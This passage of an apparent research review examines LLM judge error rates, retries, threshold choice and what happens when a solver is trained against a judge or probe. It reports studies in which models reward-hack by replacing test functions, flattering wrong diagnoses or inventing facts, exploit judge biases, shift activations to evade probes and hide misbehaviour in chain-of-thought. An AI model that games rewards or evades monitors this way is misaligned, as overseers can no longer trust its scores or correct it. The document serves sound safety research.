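Error rates can also change with the solver. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A judge may be especially lenient toward its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision-language models checked answers to questions about medical images and accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the models' odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if they had produced it themselves.

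The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is *Youden's J*, an unpaired version of paired discrimination. If J is zero, the judge flags shortcuts and honest runs equally often, so its flag rate can't show how common shortcuts are. If J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of both problems at once. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an estimated difference near zero, but the interval ran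 from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler also tried PPI++, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, which overstated the lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### What a clean test can establish

The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's support-desk study flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false rejection rate still extends to about 3.6%. A judge with a false rejection rate of *f* passes all of *n* independent clean runs with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is 2.5% when *n* = 100 and *f* is about 3.6%.

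A false rejection rate of 3.6% matters a lot when faults are rare. The judge caught 86% of the planted faults. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 100% with no false rejections but only 55% with a false rejection rate of 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates a precision of 9% at the same base rate for the judge that saw only the reply. To lower the upper end of the interval to 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 740 clean runs without a false rejection. Precision would then be at least 90% if the judge still caught 86% of the faults.

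Samples of shortcuts are often even smaller. By the same calculation, a judge that catches all four shortcuts in a test could still have a false acceptance rate of up to 60%.

### Retries

Evaluators often give a solver several attempts at each task and count it as solved if they accept any of them. Suppose the solver can't do a task honestly but takes a shortcut on every attempt, and the judge accepts each shortcut with probability 0.4. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five attempts is

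1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 1 − 0.078 ≈ 0.92.

Retries raise the score mainly on tasks that the solver can't do, because the judge already accepts an honest solution 95% of the time on the first attempt.

Verdicts on attempts at the same task are often not independent, because the solver may repeat a shortcut that the judge consistently accepts or catches. In the extreme case, the judge always accepts 40% of shortcuts and always catches the rest. Repeating the same shortcut five times then succeeds on 40% of tasks, the same as trying it once.

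*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this dependence for rule-based checkers of math answers. The checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same problem, which makes eight answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is. If the judge's verdicts on shortcuts had the same correlation, and its acceptance probability followed a beta distribution across shortcuts, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 64% of the time, compared with 92% if the verdicts were independent. A solver that tried a different shortcut each time would probably do better than 64%.

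Shared errors limit the effect of retries, but they also make extra checks less useful. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) considers a case where half the answers are wrong and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five independent checks is wrong 0.24% of the time, but if the checks have a correlation of 0.3, it is wrong 4.7% of the time, about 20 times as often. Using different models helps less than one might hope. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

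Retries do little harm if false acceptances are rare enough. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that allowing *N* attempts lowers the share of tasks solved correctly by at most *N* times the average false acceptance rate. With five attempts and a rate of 0.1%, the share falls by at most half a percentage point. At a rate of 40%, the bound is 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because a share can't fall by more than 100.

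In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models attempt short programming tasks repeatedly until a program passed a limited set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong tended to rise with the number of attempts, because the tasks that needed many attempts were harder. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when they treated computation as free. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

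### Choosing a threshold

Many judges return a score, or vote several times, so an evaluator can choose what score or how many votes it takes to flag a run. Suppose a stricter threshold in the original example catches 90% of shortcuts and flags 20% of honest runs. It misses 10 shortcuts instead of 40 but wrongly flags 180 honest runs instead of 45. The stricter threshold is better if missing a shortcut is more than 4.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest run. If only 1% of runs are shortcuts, missing one has to be about 50 times as bad.

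Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a case where false rejections are the costlier error. Mathematicians have to check many AI-written proofs, few of them valid. Discarding a valid proof may lose a discovery, whereas passing an invalid one only wastes a reviewer's time. The researchers therefore limit the false rejection rate first, to 5% for example, and then reject as many invalid proofs as possible. If a share *p* of the proofs is valid, the number that people must read for each valid one they receive is

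1 + (1 − *p*)(false acceptance rate) / (*p*(1 − false rejection rate)).

The OSVerify system first searches a proof for possible errors and then checks each one separately, since confirming a specific error is easier than finding it. The table shows what share of invalid proofs the model gpt-oss-120b rejected on Putnam competition problems.

| Method | No false rejections | Up to 5% | Up to 10% |
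|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 verdicts on the whole proof | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |

If one proof in ten is valid and each method wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs, reviewers would read about 6.8 proofs per valid one after voting and 3.8 after OSVerify without the extra training. The researchers chose each threshold using the same proofs they report results on, so the false rejection rate could be higher on new proofs.

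When nobody checks the runs a judge accepts, false acceptances become the more serious error. An accepted shortcut goes into a published score or a software product, and Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances usually do more harm in training too. An evaluator can then choose the stricter threshold and have people review the flagged runs instead of the accepted ones. In the original example, this means reading 270 runs. If the reviewers correctly restore the 180 honest ones, 10 of the 910 accepted runs, or 1.1%, are shortcuts.

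## What happens when a solver is trained against the judge?

A judge's error rates are measured on a fixed set of runs. When a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a reward to train a solver, rewarded runs become more common, including shortcuts that the judge wrongly accepts. An error that was rare in the test set can therefore become frequent.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of the common shortcuts, which make up 99% of the shortcuts in the test set, and never catches the rare kind that makes up the other 1%. The false acceptance rate on the test set is 0.99 × 5% + 1%, or about 6%. Training then penalizes most of the common shortcuts and rewards all of the rare ones. If the solver ends up using only the rare kind, the false acceptance rate becomes 100%, even though the judge's verdicts on the original test set would not change. Something similar happened in Helff and colleagues' experiment,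 where training against a verifier that accepted lists of trains produced a solver that wrote them.

The rare shortcut spreads because the judge's errors are systematic, meaning they depend on features of the run that the solver can change. If the errors were random, the judge would miss 6% of shortcuts whatever they looked like. The solver might still learn to cheat if a 6% chance of success gave a higher expected reward than solving the task as intended, but it couldn't learn to raise that chance.

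### Penalties from a judge and a probe

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it learns shortcuts without being prompted to. In the first, it writes programs and can pass by replacing the function that runs the tests. In the second, it answers medical questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to detail, so inventing facts can raise its score. They ran each setup with ten random seeds.

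One kind of monitor was a model judge, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but not the specific loophole. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the solver's activations and was trained on data from other tasks. Whenever the monitor flagged a response, the solver lost as much reward as it would have earned for a correct answer.

In the coding environment, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking, which the researchers define mainly as producing more shortcuts than correct answers. Most runs with the judge or the probe did too. The solver's honest performance ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

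For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors with random errors by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed shortcuts at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Before training, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe was 76% accurate.

### What a shortcut is worth

Part of the explanation is how much reward a shortcut earns on average. In the coding environment, a response gets 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, and a flag costs 3. The solver answers about 35% of problems correctly around the time that shortcuts start to spread. With a monitor that is 90% accurate, the average rewards are

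shortcut: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore receives more reward, and Wong and colleagues suggest that this difference may affect whether the solver learns to give correct answers. The table shows the same calculation for the other monitors, using their error rates before training and assuming that every shortcut passes the tests.

| Monitor | Shortcuts flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward, shortcut | Average reward, honest attempt |
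|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By these figures, the simulated 70% monitor gives the solver a much stronger incentive to cheat than the judge does, and about the same incentive as the probe. Yet it suppressed shortcuts at least as well as either. Average rewards can't explain this, so the most likely reason is that the real monitors' errors followed a pattern the solver could learn.

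### How the monitors failed

The judge became much less accurate as training went on, with a drop of 43% in the first three runs. Three other judges that weren't used in training had drops of 30% to 34% on the same responses. This suggests that judges from different developers share many weaknesses, though the confidence intervals are wide.

The researchers also searched for response features associated with the judge's mistakes. One such feature appeared in 5% of shortcuts in the unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. Its correlation with the judge's accuracy was only −0.03, so it accounts for very little of the drop by itself.

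The probe failed in two stages. At first, the solver produced shortcuts of a kind the probe had always misjudged. Later, the solver's activations changed too, and the probe gave the same text a lower score when it was run through the trained model than through the original. The solver's training had used only the penalty, with no direct information about how the probe worked.

A probe trained on shortcuts from three unmonitored runs did better. It prevented reward hacking completely when the researchers repeated those three runs with the same seeds. It also suppressed shortcuts in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs the solver's activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe.

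### Better judges and easier problems

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its usefulness as a monitor. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B started with almost equal accuracy, at 85.2% and 85.7%, but the solver trained against GLM ended up answering 19.4% of problems correctly, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen. Wong and colleagues tried four judges, and the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

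Easier problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. The solver initially answered 20% of the standard problems correctly, and all the unmonitored runs on them ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where its initial accuracy was 49%, only 60% of runs ended that way, and shortcuts took over about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented reward hacking in some runs rather than just delaying it.

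The size of the rewards may explain this. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that makes random errors, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a shortcut only if the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the share of problems the solver can answer. This threshold is 90% if the solver can answer 20% of the problems, and about 76% if it can answer 49%. On problems the solver never answers correctly, no imperfect monitor is accurate enough at this penalty.

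A larger penalty suppresses shortcuts more strongly, but it also makes avoiding the monitor a bigger part of what the solver learns. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing useless answers that the monitor didn't flag.

Another option is to leave flagged responses out of training instead of penalizing them. When a probe did the flagging, this prevented the shift in activations, but some runs still learned shortcuts that the probe missed. Even when the true labels were used instead of the probe, reward hacking became dominant in four of ten runs. The labels excluded successful shortcuts but not correct answers that also replaced the test function, so training kept rewarding the replacement.

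Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons in the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more responses, chose easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or left out responses flagged by the probe. In medical chat, both monitors reduced the rate of shortcuts to that of a solver trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced the rate by 86 percentage points compared with no monitor, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies before training, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

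### Predicting which loophole comes first

If a judge has several weaknesses, a solver may never discover some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one training will exploit first from its *exposure*,

exposure = how often the solver produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

In these experiments, the solver produces 256 responses per training step. If 3% of them were one kind of worthless answer and the judge accepted 60% of those, about 4.6 would be rewarded per step. If another kind made up 1% of responses and the judge accepted 90% of those, about 2.3 would be rewarded. Training should therefore reinforce the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

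The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with one of seven model judges as the only source of reward. They looked for 14 known loopholes, which are kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. The model came to use a loophole regularly in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first loophole it used regularly was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs.

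Overall accuracy did not predict how often solvers exploited a judge. On hard problems, they exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO gives each rewarded response more weight when few responses earn a reward. Here the weight was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This agrees with the effect of easier problems in Wong and colleagues' study.

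In four further runs, the researchers blocked one loophole by rule and recorded, before training, which loophole they expected the solver to exploit first. They were right in three. Blocking the loophole that the solver had used first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300, after which the solver used another. Patching a judge one weakness at a time may therefore help very little.

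The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers to the solver's earlier training data. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and no loophole took hold within 300 steps. Exposure also covers only patterns that someone has thought to measure, and it doesn't predict which loophole takes over later.

### When the judge scores quality

For tasks with no single right answer, developers often have a model judge score each response against a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed for this called CHERRL. Researchers normally can't tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a bias in the judge. CHERRL therefore adds a known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

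training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the response has a certain irrelevant feature of style or format, and 0 otherwise. The researchers track both parts separately. Reward hacking shows when the training reward keeps rising while the ordinary score levels off or falls.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained in eight settings, one for each combination of four judge biases and two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the worst case, its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4.

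On both datasets, exploitation began earlier when the irrelevant feature tended to appear in good answers at the start of training. Ordinary training then makes the feature more common along with the good answers, so the solver encounters the bonus sooner. Once exploitation began, it spread more slowly if the feature was hard for the model to produce. The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast it spread.

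A related testbed, CATCH, contains programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. Lyu and colleagues report that the start of reward hacking depends on how often the model initially uses a loophole and how hard it is to earn reward. All these experiments used small models and loopholes the researchers already knew, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about how quickly a frontier model would find a judge's weaknesses.

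Reward hacking can also be easier to notice over a whole training run than in one response. In the CHERRL study, an agent was given the training logs without the separate scores and asked to find the step where exploitation began. By comparing early and late responses, the agent came within 20 steps of it on average. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

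### Train on the verdicts or only measure with them?

Some researchers argue that developers should keep detectors of bad behavior out of training and use them only to measure the result. The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a hypothetical example in which one in ten training methods produces an aligned AI, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned AI pass.

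If a developer trains 100 AIs by different methods and only then applies the test, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, the misaligned AIs probably learn to pass. Nearly every AI then passes, and the chance that a passing AI is aligned falls to about 10%, the share of aligned AIs in the whole group. The essay compares this to looking for French speakers by asking people to translate a phrase, which works as a surprise but not if a poster advertises the phrase and a prize in advance.

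Testing only at the end means training several AIs to get one that passes. In the example, 18 of the 100 AIs pass, so the developer has to train five or six on average. The strategy also requires some of the methods to work. As a commenter points out, the methods may succeed or fail together, and if none of them works, selection won't help. The essay concedes that if only 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass the test, an AI that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned.

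The best argument for penalties is that without the judge, the outcome check still rewards shortcuts. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, shortcuts took over in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems. A reply to the essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, observes that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect stand-ins for alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others when kept out of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors more openness to using monitors in training, while accepting that this also partly rewards hidden misbehavior. Neel Nanda, one of Wong's coauthors, makes a narrower case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda doesn't know whether using a model's internals to train frontier models would help overall, but thinks it would be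 a mistake not to find out.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used two monitors to adjust the reward, and shortcuts stayed rare in all three runs with each monitor. Afterwards, the monitors still flagged nearly all of a supplied set of shortcuts, but the set was the same for every model, so this is weak evidence about whether they would catch new ones. When the researchers instead put the monitor's score directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the monitors flagged no responses by the end, so the form of the penalty matters a great deal.

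In a more worrying run by Wong and colleagues, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them honest, and by the end it flagged almost none. The run looked like a complete success because the solver never took up the shortcut. But on shortcuts from other runs, the probe's detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. If this solver had started cheating later, the probe would probably have missed about half the cases.

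The case for keeping a judge out of training is stronger when the judge reads the solver's written reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that OpenAI found this problem in 2025, when training against such a judge produced reasoning that hid bad behavior. OpenAI proposed penalizing only outputs, using a judge that never sees the reasoning, but the paper shows that this can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too, and if that reasoning makes such outputs more likely, training reinforces both. The paper also proposes two ways to reduce the effect.

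Keeping a judge out of training also takes careful management. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel, any of which could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

Developers can compromise by penalizing shortcuts with one judge and measuring them with another. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. The accuracy of judges that took no part in training fell by 30% to 34%, which suggests that another language model may be too similar to the first judge. A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts therefore needs some labels from people or a different kind of check, on runs from the end of training as well as the beginning.
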